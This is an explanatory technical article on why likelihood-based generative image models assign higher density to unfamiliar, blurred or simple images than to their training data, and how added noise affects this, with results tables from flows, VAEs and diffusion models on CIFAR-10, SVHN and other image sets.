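# Why likelihood-based generative models give high density to unfamiliar or corrupted inputs, and whether training with noise helps

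## What a likelihood model learns and what its density means

A generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples and can then produce new examples of the same kind. Many can also compute a density p(x) for any input x, including inputs unlike their training examples. Likelihood-based models are trained by raising the density they assign to the training examples.

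If a model's density is high where training examples are common and low where they are rare, a low value should indicate that an input is unfamiliar. Using density this way has mostly worked poorly with image models. They often give higher density to simpler, unrelated images than to new images from the same source as their training data (likelihood inversion), and noise too faint to see can lower the density sharply. Adding noise during training is one proposed remedy. It might make the density less sensitive to small corruptions, and it might lead the model to give unfamiliar inputs lower density than familiar ones, but a method can do one without the other.

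### Maximum likelihood

Training starts from a finite set of examples, which researchers treat as independent draws from an unknown distribution p_data. Each setting of the network's parameters defines a different density p. Maximum likelihood selects the setting that gives the N training examples the highest density taken together, which amounts to minimising the average negative log-density:

−(1/N) [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_N)]

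This brings the model close to the data in a specific sense. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model is the average log-ratio of the two densities,

KL(p_data ‖ p) = E[log p_data(x)] − E[log p(x)],

where E stands for the average over inputs from p_data. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out, the term E[log p_data(x)] is minus the entropy of the data, and no choice of parameters changes it. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same task as maximising the average log-density, and nobody needs to know p_data to do it. A sample will serve.

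The divergence is asymmetric. It is infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where data occur. If the model spreads probability over regions without data, the divergence rises only because less probability remains for the data. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* how small that rise can be. Their example is a model that draws from a good image model 1% of the time and produces white noise the other 99%. The log-density it gives a real image is lower than the good model's by at most log 100, about 6.6 bits. Spread over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, that is 0.002 bits per value, far less than the differences between published models. A good average likelihood on test images is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves on other inputs.

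### Density, probability and bits per dimension

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) stresses that a density has to be integrated over a region to give a probability, and that p(x) at a single point can't be interpreted as one. A region's probability therefore depends on its size as much as on the height of the density. In the noise mixture, for example, with 256 levels per pixel value, uniform white noise gives each particular noise image a probability of 2^−24,576, while a good model might give a photograph something like 2^−9,216. Any one noise image is vastly less likely than the photograph, but noise images together hold 99% of the mixture's probability because there are so many of them.

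Numbers like these are awkward to read, so researchers report bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

Here D is the number of pixel values, and fewer bits per dimension means higher likelihood. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D = 3,072. At 3 bits per dimension, the whole image takes 3 × 3,072 = 9,216 bits, compared with 24,576 bits uncompressed at 8 bits per value.

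For a model of discrete pixel values, the average negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the average length, in bits, of a losslessly compressed file under a code built for that model, as Theis and colleagues explain. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025) compressed CIFAR-10 this way to 2.57 bits per dimension in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, compared with 4.14 for the conventional image format FLIF. Evaluated as a density model, theirs scores about 2.50. The flow model Glow scored 3.35 in 2018, so density estimation on this benchmark has improved a great deal since researchers first reported the inversion.

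Dividing by D makes large differences in density look small. A gap of 0.1 bits per dimension between two CIFAR-10 images is 307 bits in total, so one image has about 10^92 times the density of the other.

Density also depends on the units. At 3 bits per dimension, an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 255 has density 2^−9,216. Dividing every pixel value by 256 raises the same image's density under the same model to 2^15,360, because each of the 3,072 axes shrinks by a factor of 256. A uniform rescaling like this shifts every image's log-density equally, so it preserves their order. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a change of coordinates that stretches some regions more than others can reverse the order of two inputs without losing any information about either.

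### The model families

A density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, and for images nobody can compute that integral directly. Model families differ mainly in how they get around this.

**Autoregressive models** split the image into a sequence and predict each value from the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

Each factor is a distribution over the possible values of one pixel, which is easy to normalise, so the product is an exact probability. PixelCNN is the usual example for images. Language models do the same with tokens, which are word fragments.

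**Normalizing flows** use an invertible network f that turns an image x into a point z = f(x) of the same dimension, where z should follow a simple distribution p₀, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives an exact density:

log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The latent term, log p₀(f(x)), is high when z lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The volume term, the log-determinant of the matrix of derivatives, measures how much f expands the space around x. In one dimension, if f stretches a tiny interval around x to ten times its width, the density at x is ten times the Gaussian density at z. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, explain that maximising the latent term alone would map every image close to the origin, and that the volume term counteracts this by favouring maps that keep neighbouring inputs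 apart. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a large volume term also means that small changes in x produce large changes in z, a sensitivity that many older training methods penalised.

To make the determinant easy to compute, flows such as Glow use layers that copy half of their input unchanged and use that half to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The layer's log-determinant is then the sum of the log-scales.

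**Variational autoencoders** (VAEs) assume that a hidden code z generated each image, so p(x) is the integral of p(x | z) p(z) over all codes. That integral is intractable, so training instead maximises a lower bound on log p(x), called the ELBO. A second network, the encoder, estimates the distribution of codes that could have produced x. The ELBO is the average log-density of x given codes drawn from this distribution, minus the KL divergence from this distribution to the prior p(z). It is lower than log p(x) by the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true distribution of codes given x. This gap varies from image to image, so the ELBO can in principle rank two images in the opposite order from their true densities.

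**Energy-based models** use a network that outputs a single number E(x) and define p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z. The normalising constant Z is again an intractable integral. It is the same for every input, so ranking two inputs does not require it, but calculating bits per dimension does. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained an energy network on images at many noise levels and fixed the constant at the highest level, where the distribution is close to a known Gaussian. This gives an estimate of the density, not a bound. They also warn that their training does not control the energy away from the data, so detection of unfamiliar inputs may be unreliable.

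**Diffusion models** learn to remove Gaussian noise from images at many noise levels. A network that does this well also gives the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images, because the best estimate of the clean image is the noisy one plus the noise variance times the score. Two methods are commonly used to get a density from such a network. One follows a deterministic path, given by the probability-flow equation, from the image to pure noise and adds up how much the path expands or contracts space, much as a flow does. It gives the exact density of the model that generates samples by the same path, up to numerical error and a random approximation of the expansion. The other adds up the denoising errors over all noise levels and gives a bound. Guth and colleagues report that the choice of method can change the result by up to 0.5 bits per dimension. Their energy network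 evaluates 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while a score network of the same kind needs more than three hours.

### Why pixel values need added noise

Digital images store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while flows and most diffusion models define densities over continuous values. A continuous model fitted directly to these whole numbers can place a narrow spike of density on each one. As the spikes narrow, the log-density grows without limit on both training and test images, even though the model has learned little except that pixel values are integers.

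The standard cure, dequantization, is to add uniform noise u between 0 and 1 to every pixel value and train on y = x + u. A pixel value of 17 becomes a random number between 17 and 18, and a narrow spike at 17 now misses nearly all of it. The argument of Theis and colleagues makes this precise. Let Q(x) be the integral of the model's density over the unit cube that starts at x. Q is a proper probability for the discrete image. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

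E_u[log p(x + u)] ≤ log Q(x).

Since Q(x) cannot exceed one, its logarithm cannot exceed zero. *Flow++* (2019) concludes that training on the noisy data cannot make the model collapse onto the discrete values. The inequality also relates a continuous density to the probability of real images, after a change of units. When pixel values are rescaled to the range 0 to 1, each cube has sides of length 1/256, so converting the log-density to a discrete log-probability requires subtracting log 256 per pixel value. In base 2 that is 8 bits, the shift that Guth and colleagues give for image data.

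Because the bound is a lower one, it can understate a continuous model's likelihood on discrete data. Models that predict discrete values directly, such as PixelCNN, don't have this problem, and *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that comparing likelihoods across the two kinds puts continuous models at a disadvantage. *Flow++* narrows the gap with variational dequantization, in which a second network learns what noise to add. Guth and colleagues put the gain at around 0.1 bits per dimension, and the total effect of different conversions at 0.1 to 0.5. Small differences between published figures may therefore come from the conversion used rather than the model.

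Dequantization noise is too small for a viewer to notice. Zhai and colleagues give its standard deviation as about 0.002 for pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. Nalisnick and colleagues, whose experiments exposed the problem, trained every model they report with this kind of input noise. Most models that showed likelihood inversion had therefore already been trained with a little noise, and it did not prevent the inversion. Proposals to train with noise have to do something more, such as adding larger amounts or giving the network the noise level of each input.

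### Rejecting inputs of low density

Using density to detect unfamiliar inputs is much older than these models. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed an industrial problem, the difficulty of showing that a trained network will remain reliable in routine use. Novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, are an important source of errors. Bishop proposed measuring novelty and relating it to the network's reliability, and tested the approach on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with first proposing a generative model for this purpose, with a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood.

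Le Lan and Dinh write the rule as accepting x if p(x) > λ, for a chosen threshold λ, and rejecting it otherwise. If λ is set so that the accepted region holds, say, 95% of the probability, the rule selects the region with the smallest volume among the infinitely many that hold 95%. It also treats the points of highest density as the most normal.

This is sensible because a classifier has seen few examples in a region of low density, so its answers there deserve less trust. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes the same use of density to reject test examples that fall in sparsely populated regions. Early evidence was also encouraging. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a test in which a model of four classes detected data from a fifth, though the inputs were feature vectors of 16 numbers, far smaller than an input of 3,072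 raw pixel values.

### Measuring detection

Any threshold trades missed detections against false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the threshold varies, the curve plots the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that a detector catches against the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags. The area equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

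An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detection statistic, the number by which a detector ranks inputs, is more often higher for the in-distribution input than for the OOD input. If the statistic is the negative log-density, an AUROC of 0.1 means that the OOD image has the higher density in nine out of ten random pairs. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a constant offset such as the 8-bit conversion does not affect it.

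A handful of image sets recur in these tests. The pairings below are those of Nalisnick and colleagues, which many later studies reuse.

| Image set | Contents | Pixel values per image | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, horses and trucks | 3,072 | Training set, with SVHN as the OOD set |
| SVHN | House numbers in street photographs | 3,072 | OOD set for CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet models |
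| FashionMNIST | Greyscale pictures of clothing | 784 | Training set, with MNIST as the OOD set |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 784 | OOD set for FashionMNIST models |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 3,072 at 32 × 32 | Training set, with SVHN as the OOD set |
| ImageNet | Photographs of a very wide range of objects | 3,072 at 32 × 32 | Training set, with SVHN, CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100 as OOD sets |

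A fair test compares OOD images with in-distribution images that the model has not seen, since a model may give its own training images a somewhat higher density. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 separate test images, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of OOD detection, sets aside 5,000 of the training images for validation. How the images are prepared also affects their likelihood. ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels exists in two versions that were shrunk in different ways, and Guth and colleagues attribute a difference of about 0.3 bits per dimension to that alone. The smoother version has the higher likelihood.

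## Unrelated images that receive higher density than the training data

In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether density could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, as Bishop had proposed. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST. They then measured the density that the CIFAR-10 model gave to house numbers from SVHN and that the FashionMNIST model gave to handwritten digits from MNIST. The images in each pair of datasets are the same size. They expected low density in both cases. The table gives average bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean higher density.

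| Glow trained on | Its training images | Test images from the same source | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

SVHN images of house numbers took about one bit per dimension less than the CIFAR-10 photographs the model was trained on, and 1.075 bits less than CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 pixel values, the gap with the test images comes to about 3,300 bits per image, so an SVHN image of average log-density has roughly 10^994 times the density of an average CIFAR-10 test image. For MNIST, the gap of 1.125 bits per dimension comes to 882 bits over 784 pixel values, a factor of about 10^265. Overfitting can't explain differences this large, since CIFAR-10 test images took only 0.078 bits per dimension more than training images.

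The model was also reasonably good. Although it was a reduced Glow, small enough for one GPU, it came within about 0.1 bits per dimension of the original on CIFAR-10.

In the same experiments, Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension to encode SVHN test images. The CIFAR-10 model comes within 0.33 bits per dimension of that, although it was not trained on house numbers. A model can evidently learn most of what it needs to compress house numbers from photographs of animals and vehicles.

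A few extreme images could produce such averages, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted histograms of the log-density. The whole SVHN histogram is to the right of the CIFAR-10 one, and the MNIST histogram is to the right of the FashionMNIST one. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which means that in about 93.6% of random pairs with one image from each set, the SVHN image gets the higher density. The paper also notes that other kinds of detector exceed 0.9 on the same two sets, so the images are not hard to tell apart.

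The other pairings gave similar results. Glow trained on CelebA gave higher density to SVHN than to faces. Glow trained on ImageNet gave much higher density to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher density to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The most extreme case is a uniform mid-grey square, which the CIFAR-10 model encodes at 0.589 bits per dimension, far fewer than for any of the image sets. The model does give much lower density to some unfamiliar inputs. An image of random pixel values takes 15.773 bits per dimension, almost twice the 8 bits it takes uncompressed.

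### Other models, longer training and the reverse direction

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in models other than Glow. RealNVP, an earlier flow, behaved like Glow. When they repeated both tests with a PixelCNN and a VAE, the OOD images again tended to receive higher density. Neither of these models has a volume term, so that term is unlikely to be the only cause. A version of Glow with the same volume term for every image also gave SVHN the higher density. They did not test generative adversarial networks, which produce images without computing a density, because evaluating their likelihood was an open problem.

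Training length made no difference either. SVHN took fewer bits than the other set throughout training, so the inversion was not a late effect that early stopping could avoid. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged.

The problem disappears when the two sets swap roles. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower density than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower density than MNIST. These results are weaker evidence that density can detect unfamiliar images than they appear to be, because SVHN gets higher density than CIFAR-10 whichever of the two the model trained on. A researcher who trained only on SVHN would wrongly conclude that density was an excellent detector.

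### Where density works as expected

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN inversion. They tested Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and VAEs trained on the two greyscale sets, against a wider range of OOD images. Density detected many of these images well. For Glow, the AUROC was 0.938 for ImageNet pictures and 1 for random noise, but 0.075 for SVHN. It was 0.506 for upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, so density was almost no better than chance at distinguishing them from upright ones.

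The ImageNet figure fits the asymmetry. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives ImageNet the lower density, and so does a model trained on ImageNet.

Two 2026 studies ran similar tests with newer flows. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) used ResFlow, which builds an invertible network by limiting how strongly each layer can stretch its input. *The Signal in the Noise* used flow matching, which trains a network to predict the velocities that carry random noise to images. The table lists their AUROC values for plain density alongside those of Choi and colleagues.

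| Training set | OOD set | Glow or VAE, 2018 | ResFlow, 2026 | Flow matching, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 0.026 | 0.105 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | – | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| CelebA | SVHN | – | 0.016 | 0.179 |
| SVHN | CelebA | – | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.635 | 0.496 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | – | 0.582 | 0.728 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.880 | – |
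| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.979 | – |

Results for the pairs with SVHN vary little between studies. The values in the first row span eight years and three kinds of flow, and all of them are close to complete inversion. Faces and CIFAR-10 photographs overlap much more, so the result for that pair depends on the study. It can also depend heavily on how the images are prepared. *The Signal in the Noise* shrinks the faces to 32 × 32 pixels, because enlarging the smaller photographs would blur them and make the two sets trivial to separate.

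The well-known finding that models trained on FashionMNIST give higher density to MNIST does not hold for every model. The gap was more than one bit per dimension with Glow and slight with the VAE of Choi and colleagues, while ResFlow showed no such inversion. Kim and Yoon used a different flow from Glow, and they also enlarged the images to 32 × 32 and copied the single grey channel three times. Either change might explain the different result. They still group the pair with the recognised failures of likelihood.

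### Better density models

In 2018 it was reasonable to hope that the inversion would fade as models improved. Four years later Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, found it in DenseFlow, then the state of the art for likelihood on ImageNet. They wanted to generate unusual but realistic pictures and needed a measure of how rare an image is. Likelihood was the obvious candidate. They checked it on kinds of image that ImageNet seldom contains, with these average negative log-likelihoods:

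| Images | Negative log-likelihood under DenseFlow |
|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 3.4 |
| Ordinary samples from a diffusion model | 3.3 |
| ImageNet-O, photographs close to the ImageNet distribution but outside it | 2.9 |
| Diffusion samples steered towards rare images | 2.8 |
| Renditions, such as paintings and cartoons | 2.5 |
| Sketches | 1.2 |

Every unusual group has higher density than the real photographs, and sketches have by far the highest. Sehwag and colleagues steered some samples towards sparsely populated regions of an image classifier's feature space, and DenseFlow gave these samples higher density. They are a useful check because they come from the same generator as the ordinary samples. The result also extends the 2018 finding beyond unrelated subjects, because many sketches and renditions show the same objects as the photographs, in a style that is rare in the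 training data.

The inversion persists for raw pixels, including in diffusion models, which have since overtaken older flows as image generators. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, computed densities with the probability-flow method, and found that SVHN again received higher density than CIFAR-10. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, reproduced the original Glow result and argue that it is part of a wider tendency, since simpler images also rank higher within the CIFAR-10 test set. In August 2026, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still described the "likelihood paradox" as a limit on the reliability of likelihood-based detectors.

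Fitting the training distribution more closely may not make a model better at detecting unrelated images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares RealNVP models of several sizes trained on CelebA and finds no strong association between how well they model faces and how well they detect CIFAR-10 images. It also reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a far more capable generator, can fail badly at detection.

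The paper illustrates this with a one-dimensional example in which familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar data follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. A model with mean 0 fits the familiar data perfectly. It ranks inputs by their distance from 0, and a short calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's mean to −1 worsens the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because unfamiliar points are now more often farther from the model's mean than familiar points are. Maximum likelihood selects the first model, since nothing in the training data indicates where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

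The AUROC of 0.86 in this example is respectable, and the ranking is not inverted. But the example shows that better likelihood can come with worse detection, even when the model is exactly right.

### Using density to filter a classifier's inputs

The practical concern is that a classifier may assign a wrong class with high confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues mention an earlier finding that rotating a handwritten digit can make a network do this. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 can choose only among ten classes, none of which is correct for a house number. A density threshold is meant to reject such images before they reach the classifier.

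The AUROC limits how well such a filter can work. Suppose the threshold wrongly rejects 5% of in-distribution images and catches a share q of the OOD images. Every image it catches has lower density than the 95% of in-distribution images it accepts. A random pair is therefore in the right order with probability at least 0.95 × q, which gives

q ≤ AUROC / 0.95.

With the ResFlow value of 0.0256 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the filter catches at most 2.7% of house numbers, which is fewer than rejecting 5% of all inputs at random would catch. Even with the flow-matching model, the limit is 11%. Choi and colleagues list 0.899 on the same pair for ODIN, a detector that relies on the classifier's own output probabilities. On this pair, ODIN therefore detects house numbers far better than the separate density model meant to protect the classifier.

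Reversing the rule to reject high-density inputs would catch SVHN, but it would let through random noise and most ImageNet pictures, which have low density. It would also reject legitimate photographs with plain backgrounds. In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test of *The Signal in the Noise*, CIFAR-10 images have both the highest and the lowest densities. Neither rule works for faces, where the flow-matching model scored 0.496. An operator who knew which kind of unfamiliar input to expect could choose the right rule, but a classifier trained on examples of that kind would then be the more obvious tool.

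Deliberate attacks make the problem worse. Choi and colleagues considered a service that takes inputs one at a time from anonymous users, and they altered inputs by following the gradient of the model's likelihood. The AUROC for detecting the resulting "rubbish inputs" was 0 with the VAE trained on MNIST and 0.001 with the one trained on FashionMNIST, meaning that practically every one had higher density than a real image. This attack requires access to the density model, but the SVHN failure happens without an attacker. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore advised caution about using these models in "unprotected user-facing systems".

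Researchers have largely followed that advice. According to Ding and colleagues, most work on OOD detection has moved to methods built on trained classifiers. Those methods usually need labelled training data, which can be expensive or impossible to get in fields such as the study of tissue samples, where only specialists can label the data. Density models need no labels, which is a large part of why people keep trying to fix them.

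## How blur and noise change the density

House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in subject, colour and amount of detail, so a comparison between the two sets can't show which difference raises the density. Corrupting a photograph is a cleaner test, because the subject stays the same. Blur and other corruptions that remove fine detail raise the density of ordinary photographs. Noise adds fine detail and lowers the density, even when it is too faint to see.

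### Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, measured both effects on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images damaged in many ways and at several severities. Their diffusion model takes a class label as an extra input, so it can compute ten densities for an image, one per class. The model predicts the class with the highest density, and the sum of the ten gives the image's overall density. On clean test images, it reaches 95.04% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 3.11 bits per dimension.

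Blur, fog and JPEG compression lower accuracy but raise likelihood. Gaussian noise lowers likelihood. Accuracy can fall while likelihood rises because the prediction depends only on which of the ten class densities is largest. All ten can rise while the differences that identify the class shrink.

The model's accuracy averaged 75.71% over every kind of corruption except noise, so it misclassified about one image in four, compared with one in twenty clean images. A filter that rejects low-density inputs would not reliably catch these errors, because blurred images would pass it more easily than undamaged photographs.

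The model learned by removing noise, which seems to have helped it classify noisy images. Its accuracy over all corruptions was 76.24%, compared with 74.42% for a conventional classifier. Without the noise corruptions, the conventional classifier was more accurate, with 80.21% compared with 75.71%. Noise still lowered the density because the test used the density of clean images, and a noisy photograph is unusual among those however well the network can remove the noise.

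Fog mainly reduces contrast, and Guth and colleagues tested the effect of contrast on greyscale ImageNet pictures. Raising the contrast lowered the density, while changing the brightness had little effect. As with Glow, a constant grey image had a log-density near the top of the range, and an image of uniform noise had one near the bottom. Real test images fell in between, with densities that differed by a factor of up to about 10^14,000. Those with the highest density showed small objects on blank backgrounds, while those with the lowest were full of dense texture. Blur and noise therefore change a photograph's density within a range that undamaged photographs already cover.

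### Blurred faces and the images of highest density

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) blurred test images from FFHQ-256, a set of 256 × 256-pixel face photographs. They used seven blur strengths from 0 (no blur) to 50, with 192 images at each. Blurring always raised the likelihood under a diffusion model trained on such faces, and stronger blur raised it more.

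Across all 1,344 images, the log-density had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, measured by the size of the compressed PNG file. Blur changes both quantities, so pooling seven blur strengths makes a high correlation likely. A later paper, *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), avoids this problem. It reports a correlation of up to 84% between negative log-density and PNG size for a model that generates 512 × 512 ImageNet pictures through a compressed code. The correlation was strongest for density measured at a moderate noise level instead of on the clean code.

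The 2024 study also searched for the images to which a diffusion model gives the highest density. A standard stochastic sampler starts from pure noise and repeats two operations: it removes some of the noise that the network predicts, then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The high-density sampler works in two stages:

1. It samples normally until the image reaches a chosen noise level t.
2. From there it takes the same denoising steps but adds no fresh noise.

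If the data were Gaussian, the second stage would end within a small error of the most probable clean image given the partly noisy one. For photographs, it only approximates that image. An exact version exists in theory, but each step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as one evaluation of the network for CIFAR-10, and roughly 400,000 times as much for 256 × 256-pixel images.

The approximation works well enough for this purpose. On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues took partly noisy images at several noise levels and compared the high-density sampler's result with 512 ordinary completions, none of which had a higher density. The table gives average bits per dimension for the standard sampler and for the high-density sampler at the setting that reached the highest density.

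| Model trained on | Standard sampler | High-density sampler |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.44 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| FFHQ-256 faces | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

Values can be negative because a continuous density can exceed one. For the faces, the gap of 5.02 bits per dimension amounts to nearly a million bits per image.

These images do not look like the training data. They are blurry when the second stage starts at a low noise level, cartoon-like at a moderate level, and blank at a high level. The training sets contain no cartoons. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, gave similar blurry and cartoon-like results.

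The 2025 study controls the density more finely by adding a multiple of the score to the sampler's direction at each step. The multiple is chosen so that the log-density follows a preset path. The same starting noise then yields a smooth version of a picture at high density and a textured one at low density. Within the normal range, a low-density image is therefore often a detailed photograph, and only extremely low densities produce broken images.

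### Faint noise on house numbers

If SVHN gets high density under a CIFAR-10 model because its images lack detail, adding any kind of detail should remove that advantage. Kim and Yoon tested this with two Glow models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CelebA. They added Gaussian noise to only the SVHN images, raising its standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.02 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and used each model's density to distinguish SVHN from the training set.

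The AUROC stayed near zero with the faintest noise, rose steadily with the noise level, and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01, or 2.6 of the 255 steps between black and white. The low starting point makes sense because dequantization already adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0011.

An AUROC near 1 here means only that the model separates noisy images from clean ones, so it doesn't show that noise corrects the inversion. The test requires knowing in advance which images are house numbers, because the same noise would also lower the density of CIFAR-10 photographs. Kim and Yoon's proposed detector therefore varies the noise with each input's similarity to the training images.

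Lu and colleagues ran a similar test with Glow at a single noise level. The noise moved the distribution of SVHN log-densities below that of CIFAR-10. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but its reported change in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two brightness steps.

Nalisnick and colleagues had suggested that SVHN gets high density because its pixel values vary less than those of CIFAR-10. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet it reversed which set got higher density. Overall pixel variance therefore can't explain the order.

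Kim and Yoon also replaced the house numbers with pure Gaussian noise centred on zero, which is nearly a blank image when the standard deviation is tiny. The detection AUROC again approached 1 as the noise grew. This happened at smaller noise levels for models trained on SVHN or CelebA than for models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so the same noise can receive low density from one model but not from another.

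### A Gaussian model with coarse and fine directions

A simple Gaussian model reproduces both effects. Suppose an image has many independent directions in which it can vary. A few are coarse, such as a gradual change from a light sky to dark ground, and have variance 1. The rest are fine, such as the contrast between neighbouring pixels, and have variance 0.0001. If x is an image's position along a direction with variance s², that direction contributes

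−x² / (2s²) − ½ log(2πs²)

to the log-density. The second term is the same for every image. For images drawn from the model, x² averages s², so the first term averages −0.5. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Removing all fine detail sets x to zero in the fine directions. The first term then rises from an average of −0.5 to 0, which raises the log-density by 0.5 nats per fine direction. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ raises the average of x² by σ², which lowers the average log-density by σ² / (2s²) nats. For σ = 0.02, the drop is 0.0004 / 0.0002 = 2 nats in each fine direction, but only 0.0004 / 2 = 0.0002 nats in each coarse one.

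| Change to the image | Each coarse direction | Each fine direction |
|---|---|---|
| Remove fine detail | 0 | +0.5 nats |
| Add noise with σ = 0.02 | −0.0002 nats | −2 nats |
| Halve the contrast | +0.375 nats | +0.375 nats |

For an image with 3,072 directions, 3,000 of them fine, removing the detail raises the log-density by 1,500 nats, or 0.70 bits per dimension. Adding the noise lowers it by about 6,000 nats, or 2.8 bits per dimension, almost all of it from the fine directions. The increase from blur is limited because blur can't remove more detail than the image has, while the decrease from noise grows with the square of the noise's standard deviation.

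The contrast results of Guth and colleagues also fit this explanation. Halving the contrast moves the image closer to the centre in every direction, so the small gains in log-density add up. Changing the brightness shifts the image along a single coarse direction, and a shift of one standard deviation lowers the log-density of the whole image by 0.5 nats on average.

The SVHN tests work the same way. Images with no fine detail start with an advantage of 0.5 nats per fine direction, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cancels it exactly. This noise level is close to the figure for Glow because of the variance chosen for the example. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064, the level in Lu and colleagues' test, raises the variance along a fine direction of a typical image by 41%, but raises the image's total variance by less than 0.2%. Their result therefore counts against explanations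 that use overall pixel variance, but does not rule out those that consider each direction separately.

The example also explains some of the high-density sampler's output. In a Gaussian model, the most probable clean image is the noisy one with its component along each direction multiplied by s² / (s² + σ²). When the noise level σ is 0.1, this keeps 99% of each coarse component and 1% of each fine one, which blurs the image. When σ is 10, it keeps only 1% of each coarse component, and the image is nearly blank.

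### The power spectrum of natural images

Photographs also vary strongly at coarse scales and weakly at fine ones. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to ripples two pixels long. The power spectrum is the average squared strength of the waves at each frequency, and these averages correspond to the variances in the Gaussian example.

In natural images, power falls steeply with frequency. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives the rule as

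power ∝ 1 / frequency^β, with β typically between 2 and 3.

*On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) measured 12,000 photograph patches of 128 × 128 pixels. The exponent was close to 2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies, and the power varied by a factor of 10,000, as in the Gaussian example.

The ratio depends on the size of the image. In a 256 × 256 image, the shortest waves have 128 times the frequency of the longest, so with an exponent of 2 the power varies by a factor of about 16,000. In a 32 × 32 image, the frequency varies by a factor of only 16 and the power by a factor of 256. The example is therefore closer to the face photographs than to CIFAR-10, where fine detail is stronger relative to coarse structure.

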